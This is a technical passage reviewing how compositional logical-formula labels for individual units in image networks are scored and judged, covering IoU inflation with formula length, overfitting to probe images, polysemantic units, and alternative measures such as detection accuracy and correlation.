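Near-ties may also explain part of the difference between the networks. The DenseNet units whose formulas changed had an average IoU of only about 0.04, and when no formula fits a unit well, many are likely to have nearly the same score. The 39% is therefore weaker evidence of misleading labels than it first appears.

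### NOT clauses that no image tests

Sometimes the two searches return the same concepts with the same IoU, but join them differently. This accounted for 17% of the changed formulas in the ResNet and 27% in the DenseNet. In one case, the beam search returned

(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room,

while the optimal search returned

(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit.

The first formula suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. But the probe dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence of how the unit would respond to one. Some images show flowers in dining rooms, so the exclusion has an effect for flowers. The second formula applies the NOT clause only to flowers, the concept it was tested on.

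Both formulas have the same mask on this dataset, so they get the same score. They would differ on a new image of a ball pit in a dining room, where only the second predicts that the unit fires.

An exclusion can also remove nothing because of how the annotations work. For ResNet unit 91, the beam search returned "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky", and the optimal search returned "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. "Pasture" is a scene label, so its mask includes sky pixels, which the exclusion removes. "Tent" is an object label, and each pixel has only one object label, so excluding sky removes no tent pixels. The first formula therefore doesn't imply that the unit ignores tents under an open sky, since NOT removes only the sky pixels from a photograph.

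One can detect both problems by counting, for every NOT clause, the pixels that the excluded concept shares with each concept before it. Where the count is zero, the clause removes nothing from that concept, and the formula should be rewritten so that NOT applies only to the concepts it affects. A count that comes from only one or two photographs is little better than zero.

It also helps to compare a formula's score with and without its AND NOT clause, or with a different exclusion in that clause. For ResNet unit 45, the beam search found "(house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1632. The optimal search excluded outdoor garages instead and scored 0.1633. "House" and "roof" are well supported, but a difference of 0.0001 gives little reason to prefer one exclusion over the other.

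## Deciding how long a formula should be

Searching for a formula requires setting a maximum length, and a higher maximum gives better scores. Mu and Andreas measured this improvement for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a Places365 ResNet-18, using ADE20K images and concepts. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, but hardly rose with longer formulas.

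Unit 106, which responds to sports grounds, gained more than most units from a longer formula. Its IoU rose from 0.05 for "bullring" to 0.12 for "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", and to 0.17 for the full formula of ten concepts. The first two additions raised the score by 0.07 and the next seven by only 0.05. A reader learns very little about the unit from the last addition, "AND NOT railing".

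Longer labels were also more distinctive. With single concepts, 42% of the labels in use belonged to just one unit, and "pool table" belonged to 15. The share rose to 97% with formulas of up to three concepts and 100% with up to ten. Mu and Andreas conclude that longer formulas describe the units better and reveal "significant specialization" among them. Both conclusions may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for them.

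### Why the score rises with length

Raising the maximum length cannot lower the best IoU, because shorter formulas, such as "bullring" alone, are still available. Even a unit with random activations would keep its score or improve it. An increase therefore matters only if it is larger than it would be for a unit with random activations.

It takes surprisingly little for an added concept to raise the score. Let I be the number of pixels in both masks and U the number in either. Suppose a concept joined with OR adds h hits and e extras. The new score is

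IoU = (I + h) / (U + e),

which is higher than I / U whenever h / e is greater than I / U. If the score is 0.05, anything better than one hit for every 20 extras will raise it. The unit can be silent on 95% of the pixels that the concept adds, and the concept still improves the formula.

Rare concepts can pass this test by luck. Suppose a probe dataset has 20,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, and a unit fires on 1,000,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total. Its current formula has I = 150,000 and U = 1,500,000, for an IoU of 0.100. Now add a scene that appears in only five photographs, none of which the formula already covers. If the unit happens to fire on a fifth of their area, the scene adds 10,000 hits and 40,000 extras, and the score becomes

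160,000 / 1,540,000 = 0.104.

The search adds this scene to the formula based on five photographs. With more than a thousand concepts to try at every step, it will often find one that fits by chance. The formula then overfits, meaning it describes peculiarities of the probe images that would not recur in other images.

The same condition helps explain why the scores level off. At an IoU of 0.17, a new concept raises the score only if it adds more than one hit for every six extras, and the search has already used the best concepts. The plateau at ten concepts therefore doesn't show that units respond to about ten things. In a language network that Mu and Andreas also studied, scores were still rising beyond 30 concepts.

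La Rosa and Gilpin note that without a limit on length, the upper bound that guides their optimal search would approach 1 and become useless. Actual scores would normally stay lower, because no formula can separate two pixels with the same annotations. If a unit fires on only one half of a plain white wall, a formula has to include both halves or neither.

### Why longer labels are rarely shared

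Uniqueness also increases with length, because longer formulas allow more possible labels. The 1,105 concepts in this study can form about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, so 512 units would seldom share one even if many of them did nearly the same thing. For example, three units are labelled "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two are labelled "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as two different labels, although all five units apparently respond to bathroom or kitchen fittings.

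The share of labels that belong to only one unit can't show that units are specialised, because random labels would score higher than the real ones. If each of the 512 units received a random concept from the list, about 79% of the labels in use would belong to only one unit, compared with the actual 42%. With random formulas of three concepts, the figure would be nearly 100%.

### Six measures instead of one

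La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, and recommend reading it alongside five other measures. They compared single concepts with formulas of three concepts, using the top 0.5% of activations in a Places365 ResNet-18:

| Measure | What it measures | Single concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Pixels in both masks, as a share of pixels in either | 0.05 | 0.08 |
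| Explanation coverage | Of the images where the unit fires, the share where it fires on the label | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sample coverage | Of the images that contain the label, the share where the unit fires on it | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Activation coverage | Of the pixels where the unit fires, the share inside the label | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Detection accuracy | Of the label's pixels, the share where the unit fires | 0.15 | 0.18 |
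| Label masking | Similarity of the unit's activations before and after hiding everything outside the label | 0.62 | 0.57 |

IoU rose by more than half, while the other measures changed little or fell slightly. The pattern was similar in an AlexNet, a DenseNet-161, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and a test with Pascal images, with IoU rising and sample coverage falling in each. Coverage fell most in the AlexNet, from 0.32 to 0.22.

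It may seem odd that IoU can rise so much when activation coverage and detection accuracy hardly change, since these two determine it. For any one unit, with activation coverage a and detection accuracy d,

1 / IoU = 1/a + 1/d − 1.

Averaging probably explains this. For example, one unit might have a = 0.25 and d = 0.05, because its label is much larger than its mask, and another might have the values reversed. Each has an IoU of 0.043. If longer formulas bring both units to a = d = 0.15, the averages of a and d stay the same, but each IoU rises to 0.081. The reported figures fit this explanation, because activation coverage and detection accuracy varied less across units when formulas had three concepts than when they had one.

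A longer formula improves the fit partly by making the label's mask closer in size to the unit's. This improvement doesn't mean that the formula has identified what the unit responds to.

Activation coverage and detection accuracy are most useful together, because activation coverage alone can make a label look much better than it is. In the bird network from *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labels from the conventional segmentation model, which were often just "bird", had an activation coverage of 0.674 for the highest activations. Their detection accuracy was only 0.033, because the units were inactive on nearly all of the area that the labels covered.

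### A score that does not favour long formulas

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, had already objected that the search maximises IoU and researchers then use IoU to judge the result. Longer formulas win such a comparison by design. They proposed a measure that the search does not maximise:

detection accuracy = images where the unit fires on the label / images that contain the label.

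An image counts if even one pixel overlaps. La Rosa and colleagues later called this measure sample coverage and kept the name "detection accuracy" for the version that counts pixels, so readers need to check which version a study uses.

Formulas of three concepts had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of the ResNet-18's units. However, the single concept had the higher detection accuracy for 56% of units, and the formula for 43%. Results were similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, but in AlexNet the formula had the higher detection accuracy for 61% of units. When Makinwa and colleagues allowed up to ten concepts in the ResNet-18, average detection accuracy generally fell as average IoU rose.

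Makinwa and colleagues also tested whether detection accuracy or IoU was related to the network's performance. For each unit, they measured how often the network correctly classified the images where the unit fired and the label was present. Across units with single-concept labels, this classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with detection accuracy and only 0.04 with IoU. With three-concept labels, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.12. They infer that the extra concepts matter less to the network's predictions. But many of the single-concept labels are scenes, which the network was trained to recognise, and this could account for some of the difference.

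Detection accuracy has its own bias, against formulas that join concepts with OR. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of images with dogs and 80% of images with cats, and no image has both. "Dog" scores 0.90, while "dog OR cat" scores between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on how common each animal is. The OR formula describes the unit better but scores lower. When two concepts never appear in the same image, joining them with OR cannot score higher than the better of the two alone. Detection accuracy also does not measure how often the unit fires on other things.

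This bias showed when Makinwa and colleagues used the measure to choose labels from the beam. The search returned a single concept for 438 of the 512 units, and the correlation with the network's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36. The correlation rose to 0.53 when they instead chose formulas by IoU, as usual, but stopped adding concepts once detection accuracy no longer improved. This version kept a single concept for 245 units. The researchers inspected these and judged that for 179 of them, the one concept summed up the longer formula. For the other 66, the search had failed to find a longer formula with better detection accuracy.

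INVERT, which scores whole images instead of pixels, also tends to produce narrow labels. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* reports a test of formulas with one to five concepts on 50 units from each of four ImageNet networks. The highest-scoring labels were usually single classes, each covering only 0.1% of the images. When the researchers required labels to cover more images, scores fell, and longer formulas recovered some of the loss.

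For one ResNet-18 unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" scored 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. A broader formula, "(public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car", covered 1.6% but scored 0.82. Both have three concepts, so length alone is a poor guide to how broad a label is.

### Testing whether an added concept belongs

The most direct remedy for overfitting is to choose the formula on one half of the probe images and score it on the other. The split should be between images rather than pixels, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The search finds the best formula of each length on the first half, and scoring these formulas on the second half shows the length at which the score stops rising.

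In the invented example, suppose a second set of images of the same size also contains five photographs of the rare scene, but the unit fires on only 0.5% of their area. If the rest of the formula fits as well as before, adding the scene contributes 250 hits and 49,750 extras, and the IoU falls from 0.100 to 0.097. Unlike the score on the original images, the score on the second set can fall, so a rise would be informative.

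Mu and Andreas, like La Rosa and colleagues, report IoUs from the same images on which they ran the search. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, hold some images back, although their labels are weighted sums instead of logical formulas. One label begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They fit the weights on 70% of the probe images, use 10% for validation, and score the label on the remaining 20%.

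Held-out images expose lucky matches, but they don't show whether an addition is worth reading. A concept that really does add one hit for every 15 extras will raise a score of 0.05 on any set of images. A penalty for length deals with this by subtracting a fixed amount per concept. For unit 106, the results would be:

| Concepts | IoU | After a penalty of 0.005 per concept | After a penalty of 0.01 per concept |
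|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The formula has ten concepts with the smaller penalty and three with the larger one, so the researcher still decides the length indirectly by choosing the penalty. An advantage over a fixed maximum is that formula length can vary between units.

Oikarinen and Weng first apply a penalty that reduces most of the weights to zero. Their program then builds the final label step by step, trying the ten available concepts with the highest weights and adding the one that most improves the fit. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Makinwa and colleagues suggest adding a tolerance to their own stopping rule too, since it currently rejects a longer formula after even the slightest failure to improve.

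A shuffled control measures how much longer formulas raise the score when there is no real relationship between the unit and the concepts. It pairs each image's unit mask with the concept masks of a different image, which preserves the sizes of the masks but breaks the connection between them. The same search then runs at each length. If the score rises by 0.04 between one and ten concepts for the real unit and by 0.03 for the shuffled version, most of the improvement comes from the search. An untrained network can serve as a control in the same way.

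A significance test cannot replace such a control. INVERT includes a test of whether a unit's activations on images with the label differ from those on other images by more than chance, but the test treats the label as if it had been chosen in advance. INVERT's ImageNet vocabulary has 1,473 concepts, so even for a unit unrelated to any of them, about seven would reach p < 0.005 by chance. Allowing formulas multiplies the number of candidates, so the best one will look significant by chance even more often.

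### Why most studies stop at three

Mu and Andreas used formulas of up to ten concepts in their analysis, but printed many examples with three "for clarity". Three has since become the usual maximum. La Rosa and colleagues adopted it because it was common in the literature. Using the same length also keeps scores comparable between studies.

Computing time used to be another reason to keep formulas short, but beam search is now fast enough for much longer ones. The remaining reason is readability. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that long formulas would not help users understand a unit, which fits the finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that people miss more concepts as lists grow.

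The limit of three concepts is therefore a convention, and it will be too long for some units and too short for others. If a unit fires only on beds, the search may add two unnecessary concepts that match its activations only by chance in the probe images. If a unit responds to five kinds of vehicle, the formula will leave out two of them. Studies that keep the limit for comparability can still report each formula's score after one, two and three concepts, preferably on held-out images, to show which concepts contribute.

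## Telling a polysemantic unit from a missing word

Most compositional explanations consist mainly of concepts joined by OR, and such a list can arise in three ways. The unit may respond to one familiar category whose members the vocabulary names separately, as unit 106 does with sports grounds. It may respond to a visual feature that the vocabulary has no word for, so the search returns various things that have the feature. Or it may be polysemantic and respond to unrelated things.

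Mu and Andreas list the first 40 units of their ResNet-18 layer with their own reading of each. Three of them show the difficulty:

| Unit | Single-concept label | IoU | Formula of three concepts | IoU | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.127 | fields of plants |
| 14 | boxing ring | 0.038 | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | 0.061 | fences, horizontal lines |
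| 21 | bookcase | 0.063 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.098 | bookcases and fire stations |

The single-concept labels don't show whether a unit is polysemantic or detects one feature that lacks a name. "Vineyard", "boxing ring" and "bookcase" all look like names for specialised units. With the formulas, a reader can at least see that the question arises, but the IoU scores aren't enough to answer it. The mean IoU in the list is about 0.10 for 15 units that Mu and Andreas read as a familiar kind of thing, and about 0.07 both for nine units they read as an unnamed visual feature and for 13 they read as polysemantic.

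A short formula can also be misleading. Unit 36's three-concept formula is "boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier", which makes it look like a unit for ships. Its ten-concept formula also includes lighthouses, roller coasters, water towers and dams, and Mu and Andreas read the unit as responding to complex white structures.

Sometimes the vocabulary contains the right word, but the search drops it. The best single concept for unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. The best formula of three concepts is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.058. Mu and Andreas read the unit as responding to red things, but a reader who saw only the formula might not guess that. The search probably drops "red" because colours can reach only a low IoU, so a few scenes with a lot of red score higher.

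### What OR, AND and NOT can show

An OR in a unit's explanation shows that the unit fires on some instances of each concept it joins, often enough to raise the score. It does not show whether the unit fires on all of these concepts for the same reason.

AND narrows a description, so a formula must contain at least one OR to describe a polysemantic unit. Each pixel has only one object label, so AND cannot join two objects or show that a unit fires only when a bed is next to a lamp. It can join an object to a scene or a colour, as in "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", the formula for four units. This formula suggests that those units fire more on beds in bedrooms than on other beds, but the bedroom itself may not matter, since beds in bedrooms may look different from beds in hospitals.

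A NOT clause can show that a unit prefers one variety of a thing. Unit 483 has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and Mu and Andreas read it as a detector of water that isn't blue. The unit may still respond to blue water, but too weakly to pass the activation threshold. The formula also doesn't specify what the unit does respond to, which could be green water, muddy water or water under trees, so a NOT clause may itself stand in for a missing word. If the probe images contain no example of the excluded combination, they provide no evidence for the clause.

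### A reading of 128 units

Mu and Andreas drew 128 of the layer's 512 units at random and inspected each one together with its formula of up to ten concepts. They sorted the units as follows:

| Reading | Units | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of thing, with related words | 50 | 39% | various words for bathrooms |
| One visual feature, with unrelated words | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
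| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | 31% | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" classifies 88 of 128 units (69%) as meaningful and the other 40 as polysemantic. It interprets a unit labelled with cradles, buses and fire escapes as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate.

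The words in the formulas look unrelated both for the 40 polysemantic units and for the 28 units with an unnamed visual feature. Someone who saw only the formulas might therefore call 68 units polysemantic, or 53% instead of 31%.

With a sample of this size, the share for the whole layer could be about seven percentage points above or below 31%. The two researchers' judgement is a larger source of uncertainty, because they did the sorting themselves and report neither a rule for what counts as related nor a comparison with independent judges.

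Mu and Andreas's list of 40 units shows how much the judgement that a unit is polysemantic depends on the reader. The formulas for units 3 and 17 begin with the same five concepts in a different order: auditorium, cinema, theatre, silver screen and conference centre. Mu and Andreas read unit 3 as "screens", a kind of object, and unit 17 as "flat areas", a visual feature. Unit 27 responds to cockpits, waves, viaducts, tents, dams and fountains, among other things, and they count it as meaningful because these are "dome-like". Unit 4 responds to courthouses, throne rooms, ballrooms, chandeliers and columns, and they count it as polysemantic. Another reader might see grand architecture in unit 4 and no common feature in unit 27.

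The polysemantic share could be too low, because people can find a resemblance among almost any ten things. It could also be too high, because one unrelated concept is enough for a unit to count as polysemantic, and a long formula often picks up a rare concept by luck. Mu and Andreas also note that noise and errors may account for some of a unit's behaviour. If a unit responds to both fire engines and buses because it fails to distinguish them, its formula would list two things, although in a sense it detects only one.

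### Counting over all activation ranges

The 31% figure covers only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 random units, using a separate formula of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels for all five ranges were related, and about 85% of the units were polysemantic by this standard. The rest had related labels, like unit 455, which responds to streets in every range.

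Five ranges give a unit five chances to fail. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the share of units that failed at least once would be

1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84.

The close match with 85% is partly a coincidence, because a unit's ranges are not independent, the formulas were shorter than Mu and Andreas's, and labels also had to be related across ranges. But the calculation shows that the share could rise this much even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

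Some of the unrelated labels may describe only the surroundings of what the unit responds to, where activations tend to be lower. In this network, 93% of units had a default label in their lowest activation range. If default labels had counted as unrelated to a unit's other labels, only about 7% of units could have passed. About 15% did, so La Rosa and colleagues must have accepted default labels in at least some cases, but they do not explain their rule. They warn that the evaluation is subjective and the numbers are only an indication.

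### Why a unit might respond to unrelated things

A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022 using small artificial networks. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent cats, which activate only the first unit, cars, which activate only the second, and lamps, which activate both. Later layers can still tell the three apart, but the first unit is polysemantic because it responds to both cats and lamps. The overlap causes interference, because a photograph with a cat and a car looks like one with a lamp. This matters little if the features are sparse, meaning that each appears in few images, so two seldom appear together. Polysemantic units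 may therefore be an efficient use of limited space rather than a failure of training. Superposition has not been established for every such unit, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats it as a hypothesis. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, cite work in which polysemantic units arose from noise or regularisation during training rather than from lack of space.

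### Checking which reading is right

We can test the vertical-rails reading. If it is right, the unit should fire on rails that belong to none of the three objects, and it should not fire on cradles, buses or fire escapes without visible rails.

It is best to start with images for each part of the formula separately, because the strongest activations overall may all come from fire escapes. If the unit detects bars, its mask, drawn over the images, should lie on the bars in the cradles, buses and fire escapes on which it fires. Images on which it does not fire are just as useful. If most of the cradles in these images have solid sides, the unit probably responds to the bars and not to cradles as such.

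Most of the pixels where a unit fires usually lie outside the formula, so those activations are also worth checking. If they include many railings, fences and blinds, that strongly supports the missing-word explanation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses a similar comparison to find gaps in its vocabulary. It isolates the effect of one concept in a formula and compares it with the activations that the rest of the formula does not cover.

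We can test each concept in a formula separately by counting the pixels on which the unit fires for that concept and the photographs they come from. If a concept depends on only three or four photographs, it may be in the formula by chance, and we should not use it to decide whether the unit is polysemantic. A concept may also be there because of the search method. La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search often returns a formula with different concepts from the best one.

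A stronger test is to change the image. Gupta and Kumar took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated a unit in a ResNet-50 and used CLIP to sort them into two to five groups by content. They then took an image and replaced the patch where the unit was most active with a patch from one of the groups. This raised the unit's activation more than several controls did, including random patches and patches that did not match the group. The unit therefore responds to the content of the groups itself, rather than to something else that appears near it.

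This result does not distinguish a polysemantic unit from a missing word, because a rail detector would also respond to both cradle patches and bus patches. To distinguish them, the patches have to differ in the suspected feature. We could compare a cradle with rails to one with solid sides, and add a patch of only rails on a plain background. If the rails alone activate the unit and the solid-sided cradle does not, the missing word is the better explanation.

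Gupta and Kumar's index of polysemanticity has the same limitation. It multiplies three scores, which measure how well separated the groups are, how closely they match the dataset's class labels, and how clearly each group matches one text description. CLIP sorts images largely by what they depict, so a rail detector's patches could separate neatly into cradles, buses and fire escapes and give a high index. The first score is also flawed. To estimate the separation expected by chance, they rotate the CLIP vectors and group them again, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the rotated groups are just as well separated as the originals. The index was higher in the last stage of the ResNet-50 than in the stage before it, but this is weak evidence that deeper units are more polysemantic.

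**Adding the suspected word.** If the parts seem to belong to a familiar category, we can merge their masks under a broader name and score the result. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* did something similar when labels from human masks and a segmentation model disagreed. It looked up the mismatched concepts in WordNet, a database that links words to broader terms, and relabelled the images with the broader term. This resolved only 4% of all concepts. WordNet did not provide a shared term for "cushion" and "pillow", so the lack of one does not show that two things are unrelated.

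For a visual feature, someone has to draw new masks, since segmentation models handle patterns poorly. Take some invented numbers. The unit fires on 5,000 pixels, and the formula for cradles, buses and fire escapes covers 9,500, with 1,400 in both. Vertical rails cover 12,000 pixels, and the unit fires on 3,000 of them. The scores are

formula: 1,400 / (5,000 + 9,500 − 1,400) = 0.107
vertical rails: 3,000 / (5,000 + 12,000 − 3,000) = 0.214.

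The new word fits twice as well as the three old ones together. We can then check whether the unit also responds to parts of buses other than their rails. Suppose 5,000 bus pixels are not on rails, and the unit fires on only 50 of them. Adding "OR autobus" then lowers the score to 3,050 / 18,950 = 0.161, so the bus was probably in the original formula only because of its rails. If the unit fired on 2,000 of those pixels instead, the score would rise to 5,000 / 17,000 = 0.294, and rails could not be the whole explanation.

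A correct word can still score too low on IoU to be chosen if it covers too much of the images, as "red" probably did for unit 32. In that case, it is more informative to compare the word's share of all pixels with its share of the pixels where the unit fires. If vertical lines of all kinds cover 20% of all pixels but 70% of those where the unit fires, the overlap is 3.5 times what we would expect by chance, even if the IoU is low.

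Searching one kind of word at a time can also help, so that broad features do not compete with objects. The open-vocabulary study did this for a unit in its bird network, first with species, colours and shapes, and then with body parts. The separate formulas showed that the unit matched both certain kinds of bird and certain parts of them, which was harder to see from one short formula.

Two parts of a formula may seem unrelated but often appear in the same photograph. The unit may then respond to only one of them, or to a setting that contains both. Mu and Andreas read unit 10 as polysemantic, for mountains and highways. If most highways in the training photographs run through mountains, the unit may respond to a single kind of landscape. The training images are the right place to check how often the parts appear together, because the unit learned from them. These images seldom have annotations,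 so a segmentation model may have to supply the labels.

The open-vocabulary study offers a rough scale for this. It counted two mismatched concepts as highly related if they appeared together in more than half of the images that activated the explanation, and as nearly interchangeable above 75%, as with "traffic light" and "road". By this measure, 17% of all concepts were highly related and 8% were nearly interchangeable.

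A unit is harder to interpret when the things it responds to rarely appear together. We would expect this if superposition made unrelated things share a unit, because interference then does the network little harm. But cradles and fire escapes also rarely appear in the same photograph, and Mu and Andreas think one shared feature explains why a unit responds to both. So we can call a unit polysemantic only after looking for a common feature and failing to find one, and a better guess could still show that we were wrong.

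## Testing whether a label predicts when the unit fires

If a label is good, the unit should fire on new images where the label applies and not elsewhere. The earliest tests checked only part of this, because they used only images on which the unit was already firing.

### What raters see in the strongest images

Bau and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared their automatic labels with human descriptions. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they showed raters 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked them to say yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the regions. One group of raters had already accepted the human descriptions before a second group judged them.

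| Layer | Units compared | Human descriptions accepted again | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human descriptions had all passed once already, so the third column shows how much raters disagree with each other, which makes it a more realistic ceiling for the automatic labels than 100%. The table covers 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer, and 71% of those is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer.

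This test cannot show that a label is too broad. Suppose a unit responds only to table lamps. All 15 regions then show table lamps, and a rater can reasonably accept "table lamp", "lamp" or even "furniture". The raters never see the images of ceiling lamps and chairs on which the unit does not fire, which would show that "lamp" and "furniture" are too broad.

### A butterfly unit and 49 bus units

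How much this matters became clearer when Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 721,536 images that it classified correctly. One of their examples, unit 1199, is in the first fully connected layer, where a unit gives one number per image instead of a grid. It seems to respond to Monarch butterflies:

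| Measure | Value for unit 1199 |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest images that show Monarchs ("precision") | 0.98 |
| Mean activation for Monarchs minus the mean for other images, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Share of Monarchs above a threshold minus share of other images above it, at the best threshold ("maximum informedness") | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarchs that are among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |

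The first three values look excellent. The second means the unit's average activation is 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other images. But the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly include only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs don't activate it at all. Of the images above the threshold with the best informedness, more than 99% show something other than a Monarch. Gale and colleagues conclude that "butterfly detector" is a misleading name for this unit, and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors.

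Two of these figures are less bad than they look. A threshold that lets through 60 images can catch at most 60 Monarchs, or 4.8% of them, so the unit did almost as well as possible at that threshold. Monarchs are also rare, appearing in only about one image in 580. If just 10% of the other images passed a threshold, there would be 72,000 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits. The unit does well on informedness, which doesn't depend on how rare Monarchs are. Its score of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, higher than the 85.6% that the 2020 dissection study reported for its airplane unit.

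The stronger evidence is that Monarchs occur at every activation level, from zero to the unit's maximum, so no threshold separates them cleanly from other images. Gale and colleagues' strictest measure is the share of a category's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image outside the category. The highest score among all the hidden units they examined was 8%, also for a Monarch unit.

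Gale and colleagues also examined 49 units in three networks that network dissection had labelled "bus". Their test set had 100,000 ImageNet images, of which 300 belonged to a bus class. For each unit, they counted the buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. The 2014 survey of AlexNet units had required 75% for an object detector, and none of the 49 units reached 60%. Some examples:

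| Network | Unit | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 191 | 0.15 | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 582 | 0.08 | 58 |

The unit with the most buses had the lowest IoU of the four, so a higher IoU did not reliably mean a better bus classifier.

In defence of network dissection, the two methods test different things. IoU measures where in an image the unit fires, using Broden's annotations. Gale and colleagues measured how strongly a unit responds to whole ImageNet images, each of which has only one class. A photograph of a street with a bus in it may be labelled "traffic light", and would then count as an error. Buses are also so rare in the test set that 100 random images would include 0.3 of them on average, so a unit with 58 buses among its 100 strongest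 images is far above chance. But these points don't justify calling a unit like 494 a good bus detector, because at least a few of its 100 strongest images should then show buses.

The disagreement is partly about the word "detector". Bau and colleagues define it as a unit with an IoU above 0.04, and Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of standard is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Applied to pixels, this would require

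IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) > 1/3,

because both of the other terms must be smaller than the number of hits. Even the best "train" unit in ResNet-152, at 0.293, falls short. A unit can therefore earn the label "bus" without being able to tell buses from everything else.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 measures within one framework, NeuronEval, which represents every test as two lists with one entry per input. One list records how strongly the unit responds, and the other records whether the label applies. The measures differ only in how they compare the lists.

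Their example of the unit that fires only for pets shows why the choice matters:

| Label | Share of firings where the label applies | Share of labelled images where the unit fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share, which is what raters estimate when they judge the strongest images, cannot tell "pet" from "animal". The second cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right answer. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision, since they treat the label as a prediction of the unit. Gale and colleagues treat the unit as a prediction of the class, so their "precision" is the first share.)

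Two sanity tests generalize this example. Both start from a unit's correct label, or the best one available. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good measure's score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues count a measure as passing if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both for real units and for ideal ones that match a concept perfectly.

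Many measures fail because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 10 images in 10,000 that show a lamp. If we remove the lamp label from five of those images, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the unit's firing still matches the labels on the other 9,995 images. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

These are the results for some of the measures on real units from vision and language networks:

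| Measure | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings where the label applies | 99% | 0% | no |
| Share of labelled inputs where the unit fires | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 53% | 100% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | no |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | yes |
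| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |

The last five are the only ones of the 18 that pass. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two shares over a range of thresholds. Correlation compares the activations a with the labels c directly, without first turning the activations into yes or no:

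correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c),

where the spread is the standard deviation.

This gives limited support to the use of IoU in network dissection and compositional explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Halving or doubling the labels is also a large change, so a measure that detects it might still miss a smaller mistake.

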